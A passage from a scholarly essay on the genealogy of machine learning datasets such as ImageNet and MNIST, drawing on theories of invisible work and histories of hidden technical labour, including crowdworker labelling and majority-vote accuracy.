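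They demonstrate this on JAFFE, a small collection of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. Three researchers made it in 1998 to help software recognise emotions. The taxonomy rests on the assumption that emotions are visible in faces, and the classes rest on the assumption that six emotions and a "neutral" state cover the possibilities. The label on a single image may describe a woman as angry when she was only acting angry in a laboratory.

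Crawford and Paglen's main case is ImageNet, which had more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers had built in the 1980s. Crawford and Paglen count 2,833 categories under "person". Some of these, such as cheerleaders and scuba divers, can be recognised in a photograph, but others, such as debtors and snobs, cannot. Assistant professors and associate professors have separate categories, although a photograph cannot show the difference in rank. A picture of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

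They also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Anyone could upload a photograph of themselves and see which category the model assigned them. This was a clever addition, because most people never learn how such a system would classify them.

The historical part of the essay is less careful. UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 faces, sorts people into five racial groups, one of them "Others", and Crawford and Paglen compare these to the four racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They also compare IBM's *Diversity in Faces*, which included measurements of skull shape in the hope of making face recognition fairer, to nineteenth-century craniometry. The resemblances are disturbing, but a study of descent would also need to show how the designers of UTKFace arrived at their five groups, which Crawford and Paglen do not try to do.

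### Does the contrast with genealogy hold?

In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) called this work "illuminating" but judged both Foucault's archaeology and Crawford and Paglen's "insufficient for denaturalizing and challenging data infrastructure".

Denton and colleagues distinguish their method from Foucault's archaeology, which marks the limits of what people can say, because they want to study knowledge as part of a field of power relations. Crawford and Paglen look for hidden motives, assumptions and values. Denton and colleagues read this approach as implying that people will be able to remove the bias once the assumptions are in the open. They want to add the material conditions that made a dataset possible, such as crowdwork platforms and the demands of academic funding and publishing. They also want to explain how "subject positions"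 form. These are roles, such as annotator or dataset creator, that determine what their holders may do and say.

It is unfair to attribute this promise to Crawford and Paglen, who state that there is "no easy technical 'fix'" and reject deleting offensive terms as a solution. When universities and companies began taking controversial datasets offline, Crawford and Paglen warned that this removed evidence researchers needed.

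The complaint about material conditions is stronger. *Excavating AI* does mention the Mechanical Turk workers who sorted ImageNet's pictures at an average of 50 a minute, and it shows the interface they used. It also mocks estimating someone's age and gender from three clickworkers' guesses. But it treats these workers as a source of doubtful labels, much as van Miltenburg's paper on Flickr30K did, and never discusses why anyone arranged the work that way.

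Part of the 2021 article is a genealogy by any reasonable definition. It traces how ImageNet's makers abandoned two plans for labelling the images before they turned to Mechanical Turk, a sequence that nobody could reconstruct by looking at the pictures.

The rest is harder to classify. Its evidence is fifteen sources, nearly all papers, talks and slides by ImageNet's creators and other machine learning researchers. Denton and colleagues left out texts by the labellers, mostly because few exist, but also because they were interested in texts that carried institutional weight. They treat the creators as "discursive figures" and not as people with biographies. An archaeologist of Foucault's kind could have chosen the same sources and treated their authors the same way. A year earlier, Denton and colleagues had written that Crawford and Paglen's work motivated theirs "in large part" and that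 the two works were "similarly concerned" with what dataset makers take for granted.

Crawford and Paglen look for what lies beneath the surface, which Foucault said archaeologists should not do, so their project is not archaeology in his sense. Denton and colleagues also depart from Foucault. They say that their genealogy, "in contrast to Foucault", is not amoral and that it should lead to technical standards that others can contest.

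The archaeology had at least one quick result in challenging infrastructure. The 2021 article reports that ImageNet's creators removed about half of the dataset's images of people five days after the release of ImageNet Roulette. The app may not have been the only cause, because Crawford and Paglen say that 1.2 million photographs in the person category had already become inaccessible in January 2019. Denton and colleagues welcome the removal but think it left the deeper assumptions unchanged, which seems right. Still, the contrast between the two projects is partly a matter of name. It is strongest where the genealogists explain how labelling work came to be organised as it was.

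### The critique of ideology

Marxist critics of ideology offer a rival explanation of why people take an arrangement for granted. They connect a belief to the economic interests it serves, and usually argue that the belief is false or distorted. Employers benefit, for example, if everyone thinks a low wage reflects the value of the work. A genealogist may also want to show that the wage is not natural, but does not have to show that the belief is false or that economic interests ultimately explain it.

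The French Marxist Dominique Lecourt reviewed *The Archaeology of Knowledge* in 1970, and Verso Books has republished the review as *Dominique Lecourt (1944-2022)*. He thought that Marxists could use the book, but that Foucault had failed to connect his history of discourse with the rest of society, including its economic and legal ideologies. That complaint was reasonable in 1970, but it is less true of *Discipline and Punish*, where Foucault set the prison among the social conflicts of its time.

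Genealogy and Marxist analysis mix easily. Denton and colleagues (2021) describe their findings as "ideological formations", one of which is the belief that accumulating more data always produces better and more accurate instruments. They also borrow the idea that data has become a form of capital. A strict Marxist would want to know who profits from the belief in more data and whether it would survive without them. A genealogist would also look for causes that served nobody's interest, such as a useful website that launched at the right time by chance.

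### Who wrote the digits in MNIST?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), its makers intended it from the beginning as a benchmark for comparing methods, and many researchers now consider it too easy. The best score on the test images is 99.87%.

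Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, recounts where the digits came from. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help assess programs for reading handwriting, because a good program would save labour in processing census forms. NIST collected samples from thousands of the bureau's field staff and from 500 high school students in Maryland. The collection form had spaces for 130 digits, thirteen of each from 0 to 9.

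In an early evaluation of 46 programs from 26 organisations, the students' digits were significantly harder to read than the employees'. This may have been partly due to NIST's use of different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms, as well as to the handwriting itself. The researchers Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges then created MNIST by mixing the two groups' digits so that the training and test sets would be alike.

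The exact procedure used to make MNIST was later lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to reconstruct it from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper. When they followed that description, they got one eight too few and one zero too many. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed. To imitate the original processing, they used a peculiar piece of old resampling code, then compared their images with MNIST's and adjusted the procedure until they could match the two sets.

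Yadav and Bottou could now trace each digit to a numbered writer. The first half of the test set seems to be a random selection from digits written by 250 students, and the second half comes from only 48 Census Bureau employees. So at most 298 people wrote the digits that researchers had been using to test their programs for twenty-five years.

Yadav and Bottou were mainly interested in a technical question, whether researchers had used MNIST's official test set so often that its scores were no longer reliable. MNIST's makers had prepared 50,000 more test images but never distributed them. The reconstruction recovered these too, and Yadav and Bottou used them as a fresh test. One standard network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Scores on the official test were therefore slightly too good, but it still ranked methods in broadly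 the right order. In Koopman's terms this is close to a vindicatory history, because the benchmark held up better than many critics had feared.

A historian of ideas would ask different questions about the students and census staff who wrote digits for NIST. A follower of Lovejoy might trace the assumption that a 7 has a form of its own that stays the same whoever writes it, and would have little interest in these people, since none of them was proposing a theory of numerals. Skinner's question, what someone was doing in writing something, is more productive. A person who writes a 7 on a census form is reporting a fact, perhaps that seven people live in a house. The same person writing a 7 on NIST's form was only supplying a specimen. When LeCun and his colleagues published the specimens, they were proposing fair terms for comparing methods.

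An archaeologist would look at the rules under which a person becomes a "writer" in this field. The reconstructed records give each image a writer number, a batch, a digit and an index number. The batch distinguishes students from employees, but there is no place to record whether a writer was left-handed or bored. Every mark belongs to exactly one of ten classes. Under these rules, researchers can say that one group's handwriting is more difficult than another's, meaning more difficult for a program, and the writers cannot comment.

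A genealogist would ask how the forms reached these people, including whether a teacher handed them out in class, whether a student could refuse, whether the census staff filled them in during paid hours, and whether anyone told them what the samples were for. Wagstaff's history covers none of this. A genealogist would also study the change of use, from a test of equipment for one government office to a benchmark for a whole research field, and ask whose labour the equipment was supposed to save.

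The answers might be dull, since writing 130 digits does not take long and the staff may well have done it on an ordinary working day for their ordinary pay. Even worse working conditions would not make the labels wrong, because, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out, people can recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST. Anyone can check whether an image shows a 7 by looking at it, but nobody can check that way whether a stranger in a photograph is a snob or is in trouble with her boss. Who chose the label, and under what instructions, therefore matters much more in those cases.

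## How work on technology becomes invisible

The people who captioned Flickr30K's photographs were visible to the intermediary company that paid them and to the researchers who bought the captions and worried about the workers' spelling. Anyone who calls such workers invisible therefore has to say who failed to see them, and why.

In their influential paper *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argue that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". People infer that someone is working from indicators, such as sweat or a finished object, and the indicators that count vary between settings. One of their examples is a convent that receives so many requests to pray for the sick that it always has a waiting list. Elderly nuns who can no longer scrub floors, and may be bedridden, can still shorten the list by praying. The convent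 therefore values their work, though people elsewhere might regard them as useless old women.

What counts as work also depends on power. Star and Strauss take an example from Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, in which a slaveholder accuses an enslaved man, Sixo, of stealing a young pig. Sixo replies that by eating it he improved the slaveholder's property, since he does more work when he is well fed. The argument is good, but the slaveholder beats him for it, to show him that the power to define things belongs to slaveholders.

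### The worker as a non-person

An employer can watch work closely and still treat the worker as a "non-person", a term that Star and Strauss borrow from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Their example is paid housework in the United States, and they rely mainly on Judith Rollins, an African American sociologist who took jobs as a maid and interviewed many Black domestic workers. Employers liked to see their maids working. One was annoyed to come home and find hers playing with the children, even though the cleaning was done. Yet one maid reported that her employer and the employer's son talked about private matters in front of her as if the room were empty. Another employer turned down the heating when she went out, even though the maid was still in the house.

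Maids also had to behave as employers expected. One employer hesitated to hire Rollins because she seemed too educated, which Rollins took to mean too well dressed. Rollins arrived for her first day in a headscarf and old clothes, kept her eyes down and said almost nothing. The employer was pleased, which surprised Rollins because the employer had already seen her behave normally.

Requesters on Mechanical Turk are in a similar position to the maids' employers, since they can inspect and reject every sentence a worker writes while knowing the worker only as an account. But the employers ignored someone standing in front of them, while a requester may never have had the chance to meet the worker and need not feel contempt.

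Employers and clients can also leave workers without evidence they can show of what they have done. One maid kept a book of her recipes and table decorations, which she wanted her children to read. When she was leaving the job after many years, her employer borrowed the book and then "lost" it. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of platform workers in Bangladesh, describes clients who make workers sign non-disclosure agreements, stop them from showing finished projects in their portfolios and sometimes threaten legal action if they claim credit.

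### Work that fades into the background

People on a hospital ward can see the nurses but take much of their work for granted. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, traces this to hospital records. After a patient went home, hospitals destroyed the nurses' notes before any other records. Doctors considered the notes irrelevant to research, and accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. According to a standard textbook from 1990, some hospitals removed the notes to make patients' files less bulky, stored the notes somewhere less accessible and destroyed them when the legal time limit had passed. Nurses also contributed to the gap in the records, because many resented writing about patients when they could have been looking after them.

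A team at the University of Iowa tried to make nursing work visible by listing it. Their original classification contained 336 nursing "interventions", from giving pain relief into the spine to "Cough Enhancement", each with a definition and a set of activities. The team left the details of each intervention vague because a complete description might also cause problems.

People in technology companies overlook background work too. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, reports that Apple closed its corporate library, one of the best in any industry, during a round of budget cuts. When somebody tried to save it by showing it to a senior executive in September 1997, he suggested that the engineers should already know all this. He apparently overlooked the finding and filtering that librarians did for the engineers.

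### Work done backstage

Some people hide their own work. Star and Strauss use Goffman's distinction between what performers do in front of an audience and what they do backstage. Audiences do not see a musician's hours of practice or a bodybuilder's use of steroids. Scientists also work backstage, and their published results leave out most of the trial and error, as well as small repairs such as the removal of MNIST's duplicate zero. Unlike the maid, a performer usually benefits from hiding the work, because the result looks effortless.

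Researchers can also leave work out without meaning to. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, whose findings Nardi summarises, studied people who worked on artificial intelligence. They described their jobs as programming and system design, and left out the meetings and other conversations they needed in order to build anything. If researchers leave out even some of their own work, it is not surprising that they write little in their papers about people they hired through a website.

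### Judging work from a distance

Sometimes both the work and the worker become invisible. Star and Strauss give two examples: managers who use productivity figures to run a workplace they have never seen, and shoppers who buy goods made far away. Both have parallels in annotation. A requester who accepts only workers with a 95% approval rate chooses people by a number, and a researcher who downloads a finished dataset has no contact with the people who made it.

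Forms can also erase what workers know. In an essay on Star's ideas, the media scholar Schüttpelz quotes her account of brain researchers in late nineteenth-century England, who gave the families of epileptic patients printed "fits sheets" for recording seizures. The families were poor and struggled with spelling, but they tried hard to fill in the sheets. They also wrote in the margins, noting, for example, that the patient had eaten too much hot soup or had been out in the night air. The researchers ignored these notes, although Star thought the patients were in a sense working as the researchers' assistants. Annotators who must choose from a fixed list of labels may have nowhere to write such notes.

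### Infrastructure, and how to look at it

Star spent years studying infrastructure, the background tools and arrangements that other work depends on. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, Star (2002) describes founding a Society of People Interested in Boring Things with colleagues. Their topics included unemployment forms in Hamburg and the difficulty of measuring urine in a Dutch surgical ward. Her own topic was how worm researchers keep track of their specimens.

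Susan Leigh Star thought boredom was an obstacle to research. People tend to regard infrastructure as irrelevant to their tasks, so they leave it out of official histories. Historians of British brain research, for example, had ignored how scientists obtained and preserved the brains, which was technically difficult and often illegal.

Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases, a list of codes more than 2,000 pages long. Officials around the world use it to fill in death certificates and track epidemics. A doctor filling in a certificate is unlikely to wonder who drew up the list. The version Star studied had codes for falling from a car and from a commode, but none for falling from an elephant. It covered addiction to absinthe but not to sniffing petrol, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in Australian cities. Star had little patience with researchers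 who stop once they have found such a bias, and was more interested in how the categories help to order people's lives.

Star and the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker argued that naturalisation happens within particular groups, because people become members partly by learning to take the group's tools for granted. Someone new to image captioning might ask why each picture in Flickr30K has five captions, or why the test uses 1,000 pictures, while an experienced researcher downloads the usual files and runs the experiment.

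Bowker and Star's remedy is "infrastructural inversion", which means looking closely at the arrangements that usually fade from view and treating them as causes. They take an example from the sociologist Howard Becker. Concerts usually last about three hours, and parking attendants, ticket takers, unions and theatre rentals are all organised around that length. An eight-hour piece disrupts all these arrangements, so it is expensive to stage and rarely performed. A historian who studied only composers would attribute the usual length to artistic choice and miss the influence of these arrangements.

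Flickr30K fits this pattern well, because anyone who switched to another test would lose the comparison with years of published scores. Bowker and Star also say that people notice infrastructure when it breaks down. People noticed ImageNet in a similar way when ImageNet Roulette began applying insulting labels to people who had uploaded photographs of themselves.

The comparison with physical infrastructure is imperfect, because anyone can inspect a dataset without digging up a street. Any user can open the file of captions, as van Miltenburg did, but can't find the workers there. Inversion also differs from genealogy. An engineer could list everything a benchmark depends on today without asking about its past, while a genealogist has to explain which accidents and conflicts put those things in place.

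### Four histories of hidden technical workers

Historians wrote about overlooked technical workers long before anyone proposed a genealogy of ImageNet. In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), Steven Shapin studied the assistants in Robert Boyle's laboratories in seventeenth-century England. They operated the apparatus and recorded results, but Boyle seldom named them in print and was most likely to mention them when something went wrong. Shapin attributes this to social rank. People trusted a gentleman's word because he was supposed to be independent, whereas a paid assistant depended on his master and so could carry out an experiment without counting as its author. Shapin recovered the assistants from letters, manuscripts and stray remarks in Boyle's books. The best-documented exception is Denis Papin, who, as Boyle acknowledged, performed many of the later experiments and wrote much of the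 report on them. Shapin's study is social history, but it has a genealogical side because scientists still often give most of the credit to the head of a laboratory.

Jennifer Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999) is about ENIAC, an electronic computer built for the US Army during the Second World War. Nearly 200 women had been calculating the paths of shells for the Army by hand, and six of them became the machine's programmers. Their official job grade was "subprofessional", and the engineers thought of programming as clerical work. When the Army unveiled ENIAC in 1946, the publicity celebrated the men who had designed it. A recruiting advertisement used a photograph of the machine with the women cropped out. Light compared this publicity with wartime records and the women's own recollections. She wrote this social history for a present-day purpose, to counter the idea that women have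 never been interested in computing.

*Indigenous Circuits* (Lisa Nakamura, 2014) describes an employer that advertised its workers. From 1965 to 1975, the semiconductor company Fairchild ran a plant on the Navajo reservation at Shiprock, New Mexico, where most of the people assembling circuits were Navajo women. A company brochure compared the circuits to the patterns of Navajo rugs and suggested that women from a weaving culture had a natural gift for the job. The workers were visible, but treating their skill as inborn made it hard to see as something they had learned and should be paid for. Nakamura's evidence includes the brochure, which she reads against the company's intentions. Her history is the closest of the four to a genealogy in Foucault's sense, because she explains how a kind of person, the naturally gifted electronics worker, came into being and who benefited.

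Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a social history of artificial intelligence, focuses partly on Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century. Babbage admired a French project of the 1790s that had produced mathematical tables by dividing up the work. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and dozens of people did nothing but add and subtract. Babbage wanted a machine to do the adding. Pasquinelli concludes that the engine imitated an existing organisation of labour, which historians had obscured by treating computing as a series of inventors' ideas.

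Pasquinelli relies heavily on Babbage's writing about factories, so the people who did the adding appear in his account as a group, mostly without names. He traces machine intelligence to humble beginnings, as Nietzsche and Foucault would have liked. But he follows its descent from labour much more closely than any other line, whereas Foucault wanted genealogists to follow many.

### Ghost work and hidden labour

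The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri introduced the popular term "ghost work" for present-day invisible work in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). It refers to the paid, task-by-task human work behind apps, websites and AI systems that seem to run by themselves. The term fits the people who wrote the Flickr captions, but Gray and Suri did not mean it to cover nurses or Boyle's assistants.

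Hidden labour, a broader term, means work that a product depends on but that its users or buyers do not see or credit, or that official accounts of the product leave out. A caption that the researchers rejected and never used would not count, because the product does not depend on it. The work also has to be hidden from somebody in particular. The work of writing the Flickr captions was hidden from later users of the dataset but not from the researchers who bought the captions.

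A paper can acknowledge that people did some work without crediting them. For example, describing Flickr30K's captions as "human-written" gives no information about who wrote them. The definition covers this case because the workers go uncredited, whether or not anyone hid them on purpose or paid them badly.

This definition is so broad that it may cover almost everything. Few people know who made their shoes, and Nardi points out that with so much division of labour, work is in a sense always invisible to everyone except those who do it. Calling labour hidden is therefore often not very informative. It is more informative when people have a false picture of how a product was made, for instance when they think a machine did something that a person did.

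*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study carried out with a union of African data workers, warns that calling these workers invisible can undermine their struggle for recognition. They are visible to one another, and some of them have organised.

### Invisible work and invisible labour

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews 313 papers on labour in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The papers it discusses cover subjects ranging from motion capture actors to the women who assembled core memory, an early form of computer storage. Some researchers used "labour" for any kind of effort, including managing a personal budget.

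Following Marx, Qin and Cheon use "work" for a concrete activity with a useful result, and "labour" for effort that produces value for capital (the owners of a business). Calming an anxious friend is work, while a flight attendant's smile is also labour because it helps the airline make money. Invisible work may therefore profit nobody, but owners profit from invisible labour and may prefer that it stay hidden.

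The distinction between labour and work is useful because it makes researchers ask who profits, but it gives odd results for datasets. University researchers bought the Flickr captions, and the clearest commercial gain at the time was Amazon's 10% fee. Whether the captioners performed labour or only work would then depend on that fee, or on what companies did with the dataset years later, even though the captioners would have noticed no difference.

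Qin and Cheon also write that profit motivates people to make work invisible. It often does, but the nurses' case suggests other causes. The reason given in the textbook for removing their notes was that the files would be easier to handle, and some nurses did not want to write notes. It seems better to keep the broader definition of hidden labour and treat profit as a separate question.

### Two difficult cases

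The first versions of reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, showed each visitor two distorted words. The operators already knew one of them and used it to check that the visitor was human. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, which came from a scanned page. When enough visitors typed the same answer, the operators accepted it as the correct transcription. Millions of people helped to digitise old books and back issues of the *New York Times* this way, mostly while trying to do something else.

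The digitised pages depended on this typing, but someone reading an old newspaper article online has no reason to suspect that strangers deciphered the smudged words. Typing one word to open an email account is probably work, since a company could have paid a typist to do the same thing, and Star and Strauss's nuns show that people can be working without appearing to. But each person gave only a few seconds, so a visitor has a stronger complaint about consent than about wages.

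Qin and Cheon would probably count much of this as labour too, because they include reviews and search histories that companies turn into profit. But under their distinction, a word from a book scanned for a non-profit library might be invisible work, while one from the *New York Times* would be invisible labour, and the visitor could not tell which was which.

Suppose an AI company pays a physician $200 an hour to write difficult medical questions for training a model, under a contract that forbids her to tell anyone. She has knowingly agreed to this, and she earns far more than the people who captioned photographs for two cents a sentence. Her work is still hidden labour, because the model depends on it and its users know nothing about her. Hidden labour is not necessarily exploited labour, so a researcher who finds it still has to look into the pay and conditions.

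The Bangladeshi workers in *Ghostcrafting AI* work under the same kind of agreement, but secrecy probably harms them more. The physician has a public career and may be glad that her patients do not know about her other job. A freelancer who cannot show finished projects has less to offer the next client. Star and Strauss accept that invisibility can be good or bad, and say the difference often depends on discretion, autonomy and people's power over their own resources. By that standard, the same kind of agreement probably creates good invisibility for the physician and bad invisibility for the freelancer.

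## The ImageNet study, step by step

About 49,000 people did hidden labour for ImageNet, the collection of 14 million photographs that Crawford and Paglen examined. A 2021 study tries to explain how they dropped out of view. It carries out part of a research plan that the same researchers, most of them at Google, had published a year earlier.

### Four research questions

Denton and colleagues set out the plan in 2020 as four questions about benchmark datasets, each with its own kind of evidence.

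1. How do developers describe and justify the decisions that go into a dataset? Researchers can answer this by reading the dataset and the papers about it as texts.
2. What are the histories of these datasets, and what accidents did they depend on? This calls for close study of a few influential datasets, including interviews with their creators and with others who worked on them.
3. How does a benchmark become authoritative, and how does that affect research? Here the evidence includes citation patterns and the networks of institutions that adopted the benchmark.
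4. What habits and norms govern the collection and labelling of data today? Dataset makers rarely keep a record of their negotiations, so the plan was to watch them at work in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

Denton and colleagues planned to use social science to study the powerful people who design datasets, because the people in the pictures are studied enough already. They also warned that collecting more data about heavily watched groups, even in the name of fairness, could put those groups in a "visibility trap". Their goal was contestability, meaning that affected people can challenge and change a system as well as see inside it.

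The 2021 study mostly answers the first question, and parts of the second and third. It includes no original interviews and no observation of laboratories.

### Fifteen texts

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in September 2021. Ten of its fifteen sources are papers, slides and talks by ImageNet's creators and one news article about them. The other five are by later authors, such as the makers of MusicNet, a collection of annotated classical recordings modelled on ImageNet.

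Denton and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, which examines how ways of speaking and writing support relations of power. They looked at what ImageNet's creators justified, what they took for granted and whom they mentioned. For example, the creators wrote that only about 10% of image search results are accurate, and that people therefore had to "verify" them. The words "accurate" and "verify" presuppose that there is a plain fact about what each picture shows, and the creators saw no need to argue for this.

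Denton and colleagues call ImageNet's creators "discursive knots", meaning people whom others cite so often that their statements tie together the assumptions of a whole field. With this approach, the researchers don't have to guess at anyone's private motives, but they risk treating a joke on a slide as evidence about an entire discipline.

They regard Foucault's genealogy as amoral and depart from it, but the departure may be smaller than they suggest, since Saar argued that Foucault's descriptions of power already push readers towards a judgement. They also add a practical aim to genealogy, which is to find the moments at which the maker of a dataset could stop and reconsider. They say that their main purpose is not to attack ImageNet's legitimacy.

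### From a dictionary to a search engine

ImageNet depended on WordNet, web image search and crowdwork platforms, all of which had become available by the mid-2000s. In *Lines of Sight*, an essay for general readers, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) call these ImageNet's three pillars.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li joined Princeton in 2007. She had been working on programs that learn to recognise an object from a few examples, partly because there were few images on the web and digital cameras were expensive. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on the WordNet database, told her about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in it. Li kept the plan's name, ImageNet, but decided to collect hundreds of pictures for each concept.

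Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* presents this as a meeting of two people who shared an interest in how the mind works. That may be true, but Foucault told historians to distrust such dignified beginnings. Hanna and colleagues add less dignified details. Senior professors told Li that the project was too ambitious for someone in a junior post. Her applications for federal funding failed, and reviewers commented that the project's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman.

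WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a "synset" and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" falls under "working dog", which falls under "dog". It contains about 80,000 noun synsets. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), who announced the dataset in *ImageNet*, aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them.

The ImageNet team looked for candidate images by typing the words of each synset into several search engines. When the results ran out, they added a word from higher in the hierarchy, so "whippet" became "whippet dog". They also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as the sources. According to Hanna and colleagues, Li later described writing scripts that got round some sites' safeguards against automatic copying.

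Most of the candidate images that came back were wrong. Li gave figures for mammals in a set of slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010). On average 26% of the images showed the right animal, but the share ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 4% for walruses and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. Somebody had to look through all of them and throw most away.

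Because of this order of work, ImageNet workers could only accept or reject a label that came from the search term, whereas Flickr captioners wrote sentences. If a photograph of a child ended up in the category "failure, loser", WordNet's compilers had supplied the category and a search engine had supplied the picture before the workers accepted the match.

### Nineteen years

Li's first idea was to pay undergraduates $10 an hour to find the pictures. Her team later worked out how long it would take just to check them, and the sum is in the 2010 slides:

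40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 people ÷ 2 images per second = 600,000,000 seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to 19 years. The slide's conclusion is that "no graduate students would want to do this project!" *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) has a later version of the sum with an extra zero in the number of seconds, which would make it 190 years, but it still gives the answer as 19.

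The job would take 19 years if one person worked without stopping. Someone who works eight hours a day for 250 days a year works 7.2 million seconds a year, so they would need about 83 years. At $10 an hour, the work would cost nearly $1.7 million. These estimates are optimistic because they allow only half a second per picture. At 50 images a minute, the average speed that Crawford and Paglen report for the Mechanical Turk workers, the same 1.2 billion judgements would take 200 working years and cost $4 million.

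The creators justify the speed on their slide by noting that one fixation, the time the eye rests on a spot, lasts about a fifth of a second. They were therefore planning for a worker who looks and clicks without stopping to think. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* quotes the 19-year total but omits the calculation, which would support its argument better.

The undergraduates appear in the 2017 slides as "Miserable Undergrads". The team then considered having an algorithm sort the images and people correct it. They dropped this plan because they wanted a standard that was better than the best algorithms of the time, and a dataset made by a machine could not be.

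Li found the solution by chance in the summer of 2008, when a graduate student in a hallway asked if she had heard of Mechanical Turk. With 1,000 people working at once, 19 years of looking at images would take a week. The 2010 slides show that ImageNet had no images in July 2008, three million by that December and 11 million by April 2010. The slides also acknowledge "Dolores Lab" as a partner for the Mechanical Turk work, presumably the same intermediary that handled the Flickr captions.

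In slides from 2010, Li mentions more than 25,000 workers. Li and Deng give the final figure as 49,000 workers from 167 countries and date this work to 2007–2010, although the team began crowdsourcing only in 2008.

The finished dataset had 21,841 categories. If each had 10,000 candidate images, each image needed three votes, and workers checked 50 images a minute, the checking would have taken about 218,000 hours, or four and a half hours per worker. This is a rough guess, and the average could easily mislead, because some people may have stayed for five minutes and others for months.

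### How the voting worked

Deng and colleagues describe the task in their 2009 paper. A worker saw a set of candidate images, with the definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked the images that contained the object. An image counted even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed with each other. When six of them looked at three pictures that might show a Burmese cat, they agreed on one, split four to two on another and three to three on the third. Deng and colleagues therefore collected several votes for each image and accepted it only if "a convincing majority" voted for it.

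The number of votes needed depended on the category. For each category, the researchers drew a random sample of images and had at least ten people vote on each one. From these votes they built a table giving the probability that an image is good after any combination of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on each remaining image until that probability reached a preset level. The table below gives part of their example.

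| Votes so far | Probability that it is a cat | Probability that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |

If the required confidence level were 95%, two people both saying yes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough to accept one as a Burmese cat.

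*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* reports that ImageNet's creators settled disagreements by "a majority rule". It cites *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which describes the yearly competition based on the dataset. But that paper repeats the phrase about a convincing majority and explains that the level of agreement required varied. A vote of two to one that a picture shows a Burmese cat is a majority, but it leaves a 32% chance that the picture shows something else. The mistake is small, and elsewhere the genealogy paper says more accurately that an image needed "sufficient" agreement.

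Still, the loose wording hides how the creators studied disagreement and used it. They took split votes as a sign that a category was hard, not that two people might reasonably see the same picture differently. If workers never agreed about any of a category's images, the creators concluded that the category could not easily be illustrated.

### Three labellers and one right answer

The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. If three people label a picture and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is right in both cases, so the vote gives the right answer 89.6% of the time. A vote among five such people would be right 94.2% of the time, and a large enough crowd would almost never be wrong.

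This works only if the labellers make their mistakes independently, and often they do not. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked 50,000 ImageNet pictures. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from non-experts would not have helped, because the same resemblance would have fooled them all.

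If one picture in ten fools every labeller, but each labeller is still right 80% of the time overall, then each must be right on 88.9% of the other pictures. A majority vote of three then gives the right answer 86.9% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 90%.

The calculation also treats the labellers as interchangeable. If one of the three is a snake specialist who is right 95% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, which is worse than the specialist alone. ImageNet's published procedure has the same weakness, because its table uses only the numbers of yes and no votes, regardless of who cast them.

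Finally, the calculation assumes that there is one right answer. One of the pictures that Volkov and colleagues checked is labelled "computer mouse". It shows a mouse, along with a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other things that have their own ImageNet categories. The workers who confirmed the mouse were right, and the problem arose later, when the competition gave each picture a single true label. The problem is worse for a category such as "snob", because it is unclear what being right 80% of the time would mean.

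### More data, and a world that names itself

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* finds three themes in the creators' texts: the importance of data, the way computers are supposed to grasp meaning, and the visibility of labour.

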